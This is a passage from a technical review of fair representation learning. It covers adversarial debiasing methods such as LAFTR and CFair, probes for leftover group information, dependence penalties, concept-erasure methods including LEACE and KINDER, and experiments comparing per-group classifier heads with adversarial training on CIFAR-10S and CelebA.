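If the encoder blurs the bit so that it is 1 for 65% of women and 35% of men, the information falls by about three-quarters, to 0.07 bits. A head that predicts "yes" whenever the bit is 1 would still have a demographic parity gap of 30 percentage points, down from 60, so a small amount of information can leave a large gap.

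Unequal group sizes make this worse. If women are only 10% of the people, the original bit carries just 0.10 bits of information about sex but can still cause a 60-point gap. The same λ puts much less pressure on the encoder to remove that bit.

The information reaches zero only when the representation is group-invariant. *FairITR* (2026), which learns rules for assigning treatments to individuals, proves that group invariance is the global optimum of its adversarial game. When the objective also includes the task loss, the encoder may do better by keeping some group information if that information helps the head enough.

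### From domain adaptation to LAFTR

Ganin and colleagues based their method on Ben-David and colleagues' bound on a model's error in a new domain. Apart from terms for sample size, the bound is the sum of the error in the old domain, a measure of how well a classifier can tell the domains apart, and the combined error of the best single classifier for both domains. The adversary estimates the second of these, and the encoder is trained to reduce it.

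Edwards and Storkey instead used the same measure to bound the demographic parity gap. They showed that the gap is at most half the measure, because a head that gives the groups different rates of positive predictions can be used to tell them apart. They also added a decoder, a network that reconstructs the original data from the representation, so that the encoder would preserve information for other uses.

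Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, built on this design. They called their method LAFTR, and matched the adversary's loss and inputs to particular fairness measures. For demographic parity, the adversary sees only the representation and maximises

V = P(guesses "woman" | woman) + P(guesses "man" | man) − 1.

V counts each group equally, whatever its size, so it avoids the problem with unequal groups. The best possible V also limits the demographic parity gap of any head that uses the representation. In the blond-hair table from the first section, the classifier predicts "blond" for 22% of women and 4% of men. An adversary could copy it, guessing "woman" for everyone the classifier labels blond and "man" for everyone else. That adversary is right about 22% of women and 96% of men, so its V is 0.22 + 0.96 − 1 = 0.18, which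 equals the demographic parity gap. The best adversary does at least as well, so if the best possible V is 0.05, no head can have a gap above 5 points.

For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, so a representation that reveals sex only because it reveals hair colour doesn't help it. The adversary maximises the sum of V among blond people and V among everyone else. In the same table, copying the classifier gives a V of 0.50 among blond people and 0.025 among everyone else, which match the gaps in true and false positive rates respectively.

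| What the adversary receives | Fairness measure |
|---|---|
| Representation | Demographic parity |
| Representation and true label | Equalized odds |
| Representation, for people with one chosen label only | Equal opportunity |

An adversary that receives only the head's output can target the same measures, as Zhang and colleagues' adversary did. Madras and colleagues show that, if this adversary is optimal, the method amounts to adding the head's fairness gap to its loss. The method does not limit what a different head could do with the same representation.

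On the Adult data, Madras and colleagues found that the adversary designed for a given fairness measure tended to give the best accuracy when the gap in that measure was small. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which they attributed to unstable training.

### One adversary for each label

CFair, by Zhao and colleagues, also aims for equalized odds but trains a separate adversary for each true label. One predicts sex among blond people and the other among everyone else. If both adversaries fail completely, every head satisfies equalized odds, and the demographic parity gap can't exceed the difference in base rates, which is 16 points in the blond-hair example.

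CFair has a further aim, equal error rates. Equalized odds alone doesn't ensure them. Zhang and colleagues' model had nearly equal true and false positive rates on Adult, yet it was wrong about 17.9% of men and 10.6% of women. Zhao and colleagues show that, under equalized odds,

error gap = base-rate gap × |false positive rate − false negative rate|,

where the false negative rate is the share of true positives that the model misses. In Zhang and colleagues' test data the base rates differ by 19 points, and the model's false negative rate of about 44% is 37 points above its false positive rate of about 7%. The formula gives an error gap of 7 points, which is what the model had.

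To bring the two rates closer together, CFair trains the head on the balanced error rate, the sum of the false positive and false negative rates. In practice, this gives people with the rarer label more weight in the ordinary loss. The adversaries weight the groups in a similar way.

On Adult, CFair with λ = 1,000 reduced the error gap almost to zero, while every other method left a gap of around 12 points. But only a quarter of the people in Adult have high incomes, and giving that quarter as much total weight as the other three quarters raised the total error. COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend, is close to evenly split in both labels and groups, and there CFair lost the least accuracy of the fair methods.

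A version of CFair without the balanced loss for the head also reduced the equalized odds gap on Adult more than LAFTR did. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to both the second adversary and cross-entropy loss, which replaces LAFTR's absolute error. The comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

### Weak adversaries and unstable training

The limits on unfairness assume a perfect adversary. A real one may miss information that another classifier could use. Suppose a representation consists of two bits, which are always equal for women and always different for men. In both groups, each bit alone is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A linear adversary trained with cross-entropy learns nothing from them, and its loss stays at one bit, as if the encoder had hidden the group. But a small network with one hidden layer could identify everyone's sex.

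Madras and colleagues warn that a weak adversary leads the owner of the data to underestimate how unfair later classifiers might be. At a minimum, the adversary should be able to represent any classifier the head can, a condition Ganin and colleagues state for their own guarantee. *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) proposes, as future work, training against a series of increasingly strong adversaries. A probe trained afterwards may still recover the group.

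A very accurate adversary causes a different problem. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient it passes back to the encoder is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability it assigns to the true group. At p = 0.99 this is 50 times smaller than at p = 0.5, so the encoder receives little gradient when it reveals the group most clearly. Edwards and Storkey found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90%, and to pause the encoder when the adversary's accuracy fell below one such as 60%.

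Training can also cycle. Suppose the encoder outputs w for men and −w for women, and the adversary multiplies this signal by u to get a score for "man". If w is positive, the adversary learns a positive u. The encoder then lowers w until it is negative, which makes the adversary's guesses wrong, so u must become negative too. Near w = u = 0, where the signal hides the group, simultaneous updates with a fixed step size move the pair (w, u) slightly farther from zero with each cycle.

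Zhang and colleagues prove that their method satisfies the chosen fairness measure if training converges, but the proof assumes loss functions of a shape that neural networks rarely have. They describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their first models on Adult often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They got the results reported above by raising α in proportion to the square root of the number of steps, while shrinking the step size faster.

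Another common adjustment is to let the adversary learn faster, so that it keeps up with the encoder. Alvi and colleagues used a learning rate ten times higher for their classification layers than for the rest of the network. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports using separate optimisers for the encoder and adversary, with the adversary's learning rate five times higher.

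λ is still chosen by trial and error. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 1,000 on Adult, while the 2026 work on rationale regularization tried 0 to 1. These ranges aren't comparable, because the effect of λ depends on how each paper scales its losses. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) also treats λ as a setting to tune. When base rates differ between groups, hiding the group lowers accuracy, and even a well-chosen λ can't avoid that.

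### Recent attempts to make training more reliable

Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague (2025), in *Learning Fair Representations with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, adjusted λ automatically. After each pass through the training data, their algorithm divides the lower of the two groups' positive prediction rates by the higher. It raises λ if the ratio is below a target and lowers λ if the ratio is above it, keeping λ between 0.1 and 1. Priyadarshini and Gago-Masague also used networks built from smooth learned curves, because the gradients of smoother functions change less abruptly. As in Zhang and colleagues' method, the adversary receives only the model's output.

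They tested the method on applications to study computer science at the University of California, Irvine. On the larger dataset, of 26,243 applications, it was 82% to 83% accurate depending on the optimiser, compared with 75% to 79% for a standard adversarial method. But its demographic parity gaps were larger, at 2.6 to 4.3 percentage points compared with 0.4 to 1.5. The new method may simply have put more weight on accuracy. Its training loss still spiked sharply, so the evidence that it stabilises training is weak.

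In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) moved the adversarial training to the pretraining stage. A tabular foundation model is pretrained on many datasets, then makes predictions on a new table from labelled examples, with no further training. For each artificial training dataset, the researchers picked a random column as the protected attribute and used gradient reversal to hide it. They used the same adversary for every dataset, so a bank using the finished model only has to mark which column is protected.

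Across 120 tasks based on US census surveys and 12 other tasks, this method improved fairness measures by 32% to 75% relative to the strongest existing tabular foundation model, and reduced accuracy by 2% to 11%. The user avoids an unstable training run, but someone still has to choose λ, and Kenfack and colleagues trained versions with values from 0.1 to 25.

*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) adds a test after training. The method learns an encoder, trains an adversary on the encoder's output, and uses held-out data to check whether unfairness is below a chosen limit. If the encoder fails, the method returns no solution. This catches failed training runs, but the theory behind the test assumes an optimal adversary, so an unfair encoder could still pass if the adversary is weak.

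### Hiding the group or using it

Wang and colleagues call adversarial training "fairness through blindness" and contrast it with "fairness through awareness", the idea behind separate heads. Both methods need group labels during training. Adversarial training uses them to remove group information from the representation, while domain-independent training uses them to choose which head each person's data trains, then combines the heads at prediction time.

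The methods therefore treat a feature such as "nurse" in a loan application differently. With separate heads, the encoder can keep the feature, and each head learns how it relates to repayment among men or among women. An adversary penalises the encoder for keeping the feature, because it suggests that the applicant is a woman. Whether the encoder still keeps it depends on λ and on how much it helps the head predict repayment.

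A model can need group membership as an input to produce a score that hides the group. Zhang and colleagues invented a dataset in which one feature, u, is higher by 1 on average in the protected group. Ordinary training gave positive weights to both u and r, which marks membership in that group. Adversarial training for demographic parity gave a score of roughly 0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6. Subtracting r cancels the average difference in u, so the score no longer depends on the group. Deleting r from the data would have left that difference in place.

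If the training photographs show only young women and older men, separate heads for the two age groups can't learn gender, which is the limit that Thong and Snoek ran into. Alvi and colleagues' method could use such photographs because its single head learned from everyone. But gender reveals age in these photographs, so an encoder that completely hid age in them would also hide gender. The method can therefore succeed there only if the encoder hides age incompletely or the adversary learns about age from other photographs.

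## Does the representation still reveal the group?

When adversarial training ends, the adversary's accuracy is often close to chance. This shows only that one network, with its weights at that moment, could not identify the group. In the cycling example from the previous section, the encoder keeps reversing its signal about sex, so the adversary is right for part of each cycle and wrong for the rest, and its accuracy can average 50%. But whenever the engineer stops training, a new network can learn the signal's current sign and identify everyone's sex, unless the signal is exactly zero.

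A better test is to freeze the encoder and train a new classifier, called a probe, to predict the group from the encoder's output. If the probe beats chance on people outside its training data, the representation reveals the group. If the probe fails, a different one might still succeed.

### A test on tweets

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, ran this test on an encoder for tweets. The tasks were to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative and whether it mentioned another user. They used emojis to label tweets as positive or negative, then removed the emojis from the text. The protected attributes were race, gender and age. The race labels were dialect labels, African-American or Standard American English, which an earlier model had assigned using the tweeter's location and words, so they are unusually easy to predict from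 the text. They balanced the data so that guessing the group gives 50% accuracy and knowing the group doesn't help with the task.

After 50 passes through the sentiment data with gradient reversal, the adversary trained alongside the encoder predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. A new network with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets as the adversary, reached 56.0%. With about 10,000 test tweets, chance would rarely move that figure by more than one point. The table gives the new network's accuracy for each task. The training adversary's accuracy was near 50% in every case.

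| Task and attribute | Encoder trained without an adversary (%) | Encoder trained with an adversary (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the advantage over chance in the first row but very little of it for gender. On 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, the new network predicted race even better, with 59.7% accuracy. Group information also remained in the representations of the encoder's own training tweets. Probes trained on 90% of those tweets and tested on the other 10% reached between 58% and 64% accuracy, depending on the task and attribute.

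Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varying λ from 0.5 to 5, and training several adversaries at once. Five adversaries reduced the probe's accuracy on race to 54.8% in the sentiment task, but with ten the model could no longer learn the task. No setting worked best in every case, and none removed all the information. When they unbalanced the data so that race correlated with sentiment, larger adversaries left more information about race than the standard one did.

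Rare words may be part of the reason. Tweets that almost every probe classified correctly contained words that were less frequent in the training data than the words in tweets on which the probes disagreed. A rare word appears only a few times during training, so adversarial training has few chances to remove the information it carries about the group.

### What a probe's accuracy implies for fairness

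The total variation distance between two groups is the largest difference in the share of each group whose representations fall in the same region:

d = max over regions B of |P(R ∈ B | woman) − P(R ∈ B | man)|

It is 0 when the groups have the same distribution and 1 when their distributions don't overlap. A probe predicts "woman" in one region of the representation space and "man" everywhere else. If B is the "woman" region, the probe's balanced accuracy is

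p = ½·[P(R ∈ B | woman) + 1 − P(R ∈ B | man)].

The shares of women and men in B therefore differ by 2p − 1, and d must be at least that large. For the best possible probe, 2p − 1 equals d.

This distance is also the highest value of V that Madras and colleagues' adversary could reach, so by the limit from the previous section, no head can have a demographic parity gap above d. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019), Zhao and Gordon use the general version of this limit, that the distance between the groups' predictions is at most the distance between their features. *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation* (2024) defines a representation as γ-fair if d is at most γ.

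For Elazar and Goldberg's tweets, a probe accuracy of 56.0% means d is at least 0.12, and 63.1% means it is at least 0.26. Reversing the training adversary's answers raises its accuracy from 49.0% to 51.0%, which would have suggested a distance of only 0.02.

These figures are minimums. A probe with 51% accuracy doesn't rule out a head with a gap of 30 points, because a better probe may exist. A large distance also doesn't prove that the head in use is unfair.

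### Later tests

Wang and colleagues probed their adversarially trained features on CIFAR-10S, the image set in which colour correlates with class. Support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, told colour from greyscale images with 99.0% accuracy before adversarial training and 78.2% after it. Wang and colleagues took the drop as evidence that the training had worked. But if the probe's test images were half colour and half greyscale, as in the main test set, the remaining distance was at least 2 × 0.782 − 1 = 0.56, and the probe itself, used as a head, would have a gap of 56 points.

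The 78.2% is also not far below the 82% mentioned earlier for a network trained only on colour images, without an adversary. Wang and colleagues' results for adversarial training therefore come from a model that hid the domain only partly.

Other researchers report a probe's AUC, which also implies a minimum distance. At any threshold, the probe's true positive rate can exceed its false positive rate by at most d. This limits the AUC to ½ + d − d²/2, so an AUC of a requires

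d ≥ 1 − √(2 − 2a).

In *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared adversarial training, a dependence penalty and fair normalizing flows, which map the groups' data onto a common distribution. They trained five new probes to predict the group from each representation: a logistic regression, a set of decision trees and three neural networks. Every method made the group harder to predict, but none achieved exact invariance.

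The flows reduced the best probe's AUC for predicting sex from 0.98 to 0.62 and 0.64 on two chest X-ray tasks, so the remaining distances are at least 0.13 and 0.15. Parikh and colleagues also report the exact distance for five tabular datasets. The third column of the table follows from the formula above.

| Dataset | Best probe's AUC | Minimum distance implied | Exact distance | Demographic parity gap |
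|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Adult | 0.58 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Dutch census | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.52 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

The exact distance on COMPAS is about twice the minimum, so even a good probe score can understate the largest possible gap. The heads that Parikh and colleagues trained had smaller gaps than the exact distances allow.

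A probe that covers everyone can also miss differences among people with the same label. On the Dutch census data, the flows reduced the overall AUC for sex from 0.77 to 0.52, but among people with the same label it rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.79. He and colleagues found a similar problem in chest X-rays, where patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest tube. After erasure, the tubes were still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a probe across all patients did worse than a guess based on the diagnosis alone. An engineer who wants equalized odds should therefore probe each label separately.

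### Penalising a measured dependence

An engineer can replace the adversary with a statistic that measures how much the representation depends on the group, and add that statistic to the loss. The method then doesn't rely on a second network training as fast as the encoder.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of people within each group with the similarity of people across groups:

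MMD² = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2·E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are the representations of two random women, s and s′ are those of two random men, and the kernel k measures similarity. With k(r, s) = r·s, MMD is the distance between the groups' average representations. With the Gaussian kernel, k(r, s) = exp(−‖r − s‖²/2γ²), MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The variational fair autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues uses the Gaussian kernel.

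The previous section described a representation of two bits that are always equal for women and always different for men. Each bit has the same average in both groups, so the first kernel gives an MMD of zero. A Gaussian kernel gives an MMD² of 0.15 with a width γ of 1, but only about 0.00002 with a width of 10, so a badly chosen width can make the penalty almost useless even when the penalty isn't zero.

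The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the idea to attributes that don't divide people into groups. It compares the real pairs of representation and attribute with randomly matched pairs. *Discovering Fair Representations in the Data Domain* uses HSIC with a Gaussian kernel.

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Fair Learning*, chose distance covariance, a related statistic that has no kernel width to set. Its squared form is

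DC(A, R) = E[‖A − A′‖·‖R − R′‖] − 2·E[‖A − A′‖·‖R − R″‖] + E‖A − A′‖·E‖R − R′‖,

where the primes mark other people drawn at random. It is zero only when R and A are independent. For two groups coded 0 and 1, it simplifies to

2q²(1 − q)²·(2D_between − D_women − D_men),

where q is the share of women and each D is an average distance between two people's representations. The penalty is therefore positive when people in different groups are farther apart, on average, than people in the same group.

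For a single bit that is 1 for 80% of women and 20% of men, the average distance is 0.68 between groups and 0.32 within each. With equal numbers of women and men, DC is 0.09. If women are 10% of the people, DC falls to 0.012, although the groups differ just as much. The same λ therefore puts less pressure on the encoder, as in adversarial training.

Shi and colleagues train the encoder and head together to minimise

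L_task + λ·DC(A, R) − μ·DC(Y, R).

The last term rewards a representation that carries information about the label Y. The version for equalized odds measures the dependence on A separately among people with each label. It ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness with other methods, including versions of LAFTR and CFair.

If one of these penalties is exactly zero for the whole population and its kernel can detect any difference, no probe can predict the group better than chance. In practice, training estimates the penalty from small batches and stops with some dependence left, so a probe is still necessary.

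Penalising a statistic that detects only some differences between groups gives much weaker protection. On the Dutch census data, Parikh and colleagues penalised the difference between men's and women's average scores within each label. The averages became equal, but the best probe's AUC within labels rose from 0.64 to 0.66. The equalized odds gap grew from 5.5 to 8.1 percentage points, because the scores were still distributed differently around those averages.

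Adeli, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Learning with Statistical Independence to Mitigate Bias*, combined a dependence measure with an adversary. The adversary maximises the squared correlation between its prediction and the true attribute, while the encoder minimises it. They prove that if the covariance is zero for every prediction function, the representation carries no information about the attribute's average value. For two groups, this means the representation and the attribute are fully independent. Like the earlier guarantees for adversarial training, this one assumes a perfect adversary.

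### Deleting the directions that encode the group

Projection methods edit a finished representation by removing the directions that encode the group. An engineer can apply them to an existing encoder without retraining it.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear probe, deletes the direction the probe uses, then repeats this on what remains. It stops when new linear probes do no better than chance. Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *KINDER*, credit INLP with blocking all linear probes, but Shi and colleagues list no formal guarantee for it. How well INLP works depends on how many rounds the engineer runs.

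LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, reaches the same goal in one step. He and colleagues explain that linear probes are no better than a constant guess exactly when the groups have the same average representation. For two groups, the LEACE formula reduces to

LEACE(R) = R − δ·[δᵀΣ⁻¹(R − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the groups' averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. The formula makes the averages equal while changing the representation as little as possible, measured by the average squared change.

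Suppose a representation has two features, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1. The first feature is 2 higher, on average, for men than for women, while the second has the same average in both groups. Deleting the first feature would equalise the groups' averages. LEACE instead replaces it with half of the second feature, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. This keeps only the information about the first feature that the second already carried.

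The guarantee holds for the data used to calculate δ, μ and Σ. On those data, a fully trained logistic regression has an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so testing it there doesn't show how well it would identify the group of new people. The guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear probes. In the two-bit example, the groups' averages are already equal, so LEACE leaves the representation unchanged and a small neural network can still identify everyone's sex.

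QLEACE extends the guarantee to quadratic probes, which can use squares and products of features. A quadratic probe would detect the two-bit pattern, because the bits always match for women and always differ for men, but it would miss a similar pattern with three bits. Suppose women always have an even number of 1s and men an odd number, with every allowed combination equally likely. Any two of the bits then have the same distribution in both groups, so every quadratic probe fails, while a probe that uses all three bits together is always right.

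Other methods map the representation into a richer set of features and then erase linear information there. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti point out that this blocks only linear adversaries in the new feature space, so a nonlinear one may still succeed. Their method trains an encoder to reduce HSIC iteratively. It aims for full independence, but it has no closed-form solution and is harder to optimise.

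*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) defines the ideal as perfect nonlinear guardedness, in which the representation is independent of the group and otherwise keeps as much information about the input as possible. An autoencoder, which compresses an input and then rebuilds it, achieves this under two idealised conditions. Its representation must be independent of the group, and its decoder must be able to rebuild every input exactly from the representation and the group.

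### KINDER

KINDER, released in November 2026, also deletes directions in a richer feature space. It can edit a finished representation or operate inside a network during training. It works in three steps:

1. It turns the representation into several hundred cosine features of the form cos(ω·R + b), with random ω and b. Similarities between these features approximate a Gaussian kernel.
2. It keeps running averages of the features for each group, called prototypes, and finds the directions in which the prototypes differ. Higher-order versions also compare covariances and other measures of the distribution's shape.
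3. It removes those directions and passes the remaining features to the head.

If the prototypes are exact and every direction that differs between groups is removed, the chosen statistics are the same in all groups. In the first-order version, which uses only averages, this guarantees that linear probes on the cleaned cosine features fail to identify the group. Mogharabin and colleagues call this independence relative to the chosen feature space. They acknowledge that making all probes fail requires the much stronger condition that the chosen statistics determine the entire distribution.

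They also prove full independence under an affine model. The model assumes that each person's representation starts from hidden variables W with the same distribution in every group, and that group g then applies its own linear map and shift:

R = A_g·W + b_g

If we delete every direction in which the groups' transformations can differ, no probe can identify the group from the remaining features. In the two-bit example, W is a random bit, women's representations are (W, W) and men's are (W, 1 − W). The transformations differ only in the second bit. Deleting it leaves W, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 in both groups.

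The algorithm is not given these transformations and uses the prototypes instead. In the same example, with an exact Gaussian kernel, first-order KINDER equalises the groups' average features but leaves the four possible representations distinct, so a nonlinear probe could still identify the group. Equalising the covariances as well would collapse all four into a single point, which would hide the group but also destroy W, which was harmless.

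Mogharabin and colleagues measured how much dependence remained on Moji, a dataset of tweets labelled by sentiment and dialect. First-order KINDER reduced HSIC by only 2.5%. It reduced the difference between the groups' averages by 0.2%, although in theory that difference should vanish, so the estimated prototypes evidently did not capture most of it. Third-order KINDER reduced HSIC by 57%, but it changed the features by 54% of their original size.

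The next table compares KINDER with LEACE and RLACE, which finds the direction to delete by training against a linear adversary. All three edit features from BERT, a language model. Bios is a dataset for predicting occupations from short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. F1 combines the share of true cases a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct. The true positive rate gap is the root mean square of the gaps for all classes. The Bios figures are averages over three runs.

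| Dataset and measure (%) | BERT | LEACE | RLACE | KINDER |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bios, accuracy | 80.1 | 79.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 |
| Bios, worst group's F1 | 66.4 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 71.7 |
| Bios, true positive rate gap | 19.6 | 13.0 | 16.2 | 14.3 |
| Moji, accuracy | 80.1 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 79.2 |
| Moji, worst group's F1 | 62.1 | 61.1 | 61.0 | 65.3 |
| Moji, true positive rate gap | 17.5 | 18.6 | 16.9 | 14.1 |

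KINDER had the best worst-group performance on both datasets, but LEACE had a smaller true positive rate gap on Bios. KINDER was also more accurate on Bios than BERT without erasure, so some of its advantage may come from the cosine features, which let the head learn nonlinear patterns, rather than from removing information about gender.

Mogharabin and colleagues also trained KINDER inside a network that predicts deaths in hospital, and compared it with FR-Train, an adversarial method. Both were about 92% accurate, but KINDER had a higher F1 score, 46.2% against 38.4%. KINDER's combined fairness gap was smaller for age (2.2 points against 3.5) but larger for gender (0.9 against 0.3). Both methods were only 50% accurate for the combination of race, gender and age with the lowest accuracy.

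These experiments measure predictions and statistical dependence, not how well new probes can recover the group. Mogharabin and colleagues also chose each erasure method's settings for predictive performance, so their comparison does not show how much group information each method could remove at full strength.

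## Did per-group classifiers beat adversarial training in direct tests?

Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had tested domain-independent training and adversarial training on the same data. In their experiments, domain-independent training beat ordinary training, while adversarial training did worse than ordinary training. Most later comparisons also favour domain-independent training over adversarial training, but some reuse Wang and colleagues' code, and simpler methods sometimes beat both.

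### Colour and greyscale images

The main experiment used CIFAR-10S, in which each class's images are 95% colour or 95% greyscale in training but evenly split in testing. All methods used the same type of network, and the table gives averages over five training runs.

For the images a model assigns to each class, the bias score is the share in the more common version, colour or grey, minus one half. A model that ignores colour gets 0, and the worst possible score is 0.5.

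| Method | Accuracy (%) | Bias score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 88.5 | 0.074 |
| Oversampling | 89.1 | 0.066 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 83.8 | 0.101 |
| Adversarial, reversed loss with gradient projection | 84.1 | 0.094 |
| Joint classifier with prior-shift correction | 90.3 | 0.040 |
| Separate heads, known domain's head | 88.9 | 0.069 |
| Separate heads, summed scores | 92.0 | 0.004 |

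Oversampling, which trains the network more often on rare combinations such as colour images of a mostly-grey class, helped only slightly. Separate heads also helped little when the model used only the known domain's head, so most of their advantage came from adding the heads' scores together.

The gaps between summed heads, ordinary training and the adversarial methods are much larger than the variation between runs. Network size doesn't explain the result either. Averaging the predictions of five ordinary networks gave 90.0% accuracy, even though they have 55.9 million parameters in total, compared with about 11.2 million for the model with separate heads. The separate heads still didn't solve the problem completely, as they were 92.4% accurate on colour test images, compared with 95.1% for a network trained on colour images alone.

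Both adversarial methods had worse bias scores than ordinary training. They therefore lost accuracy without making the predictions less dependent on colour.

### Why the adversaries did badly

Wang and colleagues argue that the adversary damaged useful features. They cite the probe described earlier, which distinguished colour from greyscale images with 82% accuracy even though the encoder had been trained only on colour images. They reason that if a network naturally picks up such information while learning to recognise objects, forcing it out should make recognition worse. Their plot of the features after adversarial training shows colour and grey images mixed together, as intended, but also shows the classes overlapping.

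The network trained only on greyscale images reached 93.0% on colour test images, better than any method in the table, so the 82% figure doesn't show that the encoder needs colour to recognise objects. Converting every image to greyscale before it enters such a network would make the representation identical for both versions of an image, probably with no loss of accuracy compared with separate heads. Hiding the domain is therefore compatible with good accuracy on this test, even though adversarial training did not achieve both.

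The skew in the training data is another possible explanation. An adversary that recognises the class can predict the domain of a training image with 95% accuracy by choosing "colour" for the mostly-colour classes and "grey" for the others. This would work even if the encoder had converted every image to greyscale. The adversarial loss therefore penalises the encoder for encoding the class as well as the colour, which is consistent with the blurred classes in the plot.

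### Other domains and weaker correlations

Colour is an unusually simple difference between domains, so Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with other differences, keeping the 95% to 5% split. They replaced the greyscale images with cropped images, lower-resolution images, or small images of the same classes from ImageNet, another collection of photographs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

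| Method | Cropped | Half resolution | Quarter resolution | ImageNet |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 89.2 | 85.6 | 73.7 | 79.4 |
| Oversampling | 90.1 | 85.4 | 72.7 | 78.6 |
| Joint classifier | 91.6 | 88.5 | 77.3 | 81.5 |
| Separate heads | 93.0 | 90.2 | 79.9 | 83.5 |

Separate heads were the most accurate in every case, beating the joint classifier by 1.4 to 2.6 points. In the ImageNet version, the adversarial methods reached 74.1% and 73.1%, again well below ordinary training.

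Oversampling did worse than ordinary training in three of the four cases. In the ImageNet version, Wang and colleagues found that the network had overfitted to the rare images it saw repeatedly. Oversampling is also sensitive to how much training varies the images. In the colour experiment, its accuracy fell from 89.1% to 79.2% without random crops and flips.

Wang and colleagues also varied how strongly colour correlated with class. Separate heads consistently beat ordinary training, but by a smaller margin when the correlation was weaker.

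### The CelebA experiment

For CelebA, Wang and colleagues trained each model to predict 39 attributes at once and tested it on the 34 with enough examples. They measured mean average precision with the gender-balancing weights described earlier.

They also measured bias amplification, which is how much a model's predictions exaggerate an imbalance in the labels. If women make up 70% of the people with some attribute but 75% of the people the model predicts to have it, the bias amplification is 0.05. A negative value means the predictions are less imbalanced than the labels.

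| Method | Mean average precision (%) | Bias amplification |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary training | 74.7 | 0.010 |
| Adversarial, uniform confusion | 71.9 | 0.019 |
| Joint classifier, no correction | 73.8 | 0.007 |
| Separate heads, summed scores | 76.3 | −0.035 |
| Oversampling | 77.6 | −0.061 |

Adversarial training again did worst on both measures, and separate heads again beat ordinary training, but oversampling beat all three. Wang and colleagues say they expected this, because oversampling works well when the domains are similar, the skew is modest and the dataset is large enough to limit overfitting. The test may also favour oversampling, which balances the training data much as the weights balance the test. Each CelebA result comes from one training run, so the 1.3-point lead over separate heads is uncertain. Even so, an engineer with a large dataset should try oversampling before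 changing the network.

Separate heads improved results on 24 of the 34 attributes in the validation images, and the improvement was strongly correlated with the attribute's skew (0.71). Results improved for every attribute where at least 80% of the positive training images showed the same sex. Baldness was among the attributes that improved most. For less skewed attributes, the harm from having fewer examples to train each head could outweigh the benefit of separating the sexes.

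### Later comparisons on CelebA

*OxonFair* (2024), which presents a software toolkit for fair classification, compares methods on 26 CelebA attributes. It groups them into 14 independent of gender (such as wearing glasses), 6 that depend on it (such as "attractive"), and 6 with inconsistent labels (such as "big nose"). The test images keep CelebA's natural mix of men and women.

The comparison includes the toolkit's own method, which keeps the main classifier unchanged but adjusts the score threshold for predicting "yes". A second head estimates the person's sex, and the toolkit uses validation data to choose a threshold for each sex. The gap in the table is the difference between men's and women's true positive rates, in percentage points.

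| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Separate heads | Thresholds by sex |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gap, gender-independent | 16.5 | 19.6 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| Gap, gender-dependent | 26.4 | 25.0 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Gap, inconsistent labels | 21.9 | 29.1 | 17.2 | 2.4 |
| Accuracy (%), gender-dependent | 86.7 | 86.1 | 85.6 | 85.8 |
| Accuracy (%), inconsistent labels | 83.0 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 82.1 |

Separate heads reduced the gap far more than adversarial training, which widened it for two of the three sets of attributes. But both methods lost some accuracy, and separate heads lost slightly more. Sex helps to predict many attributes in test data that keep the natural correlation, so ignoring it reduces accuracy.

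A method can also narrow the gap by levelling down, which means making the better-served group, or everyone, worse off. In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow and colleagues (2022) found that on 13 of the gender-independent attributes, separate heads, adversarial training and oversampling all lowered accuracy for both sexes compared with ordinary training. Only their own method, which generates extra training images, raised accuracy for the sex with the lower accuracy.

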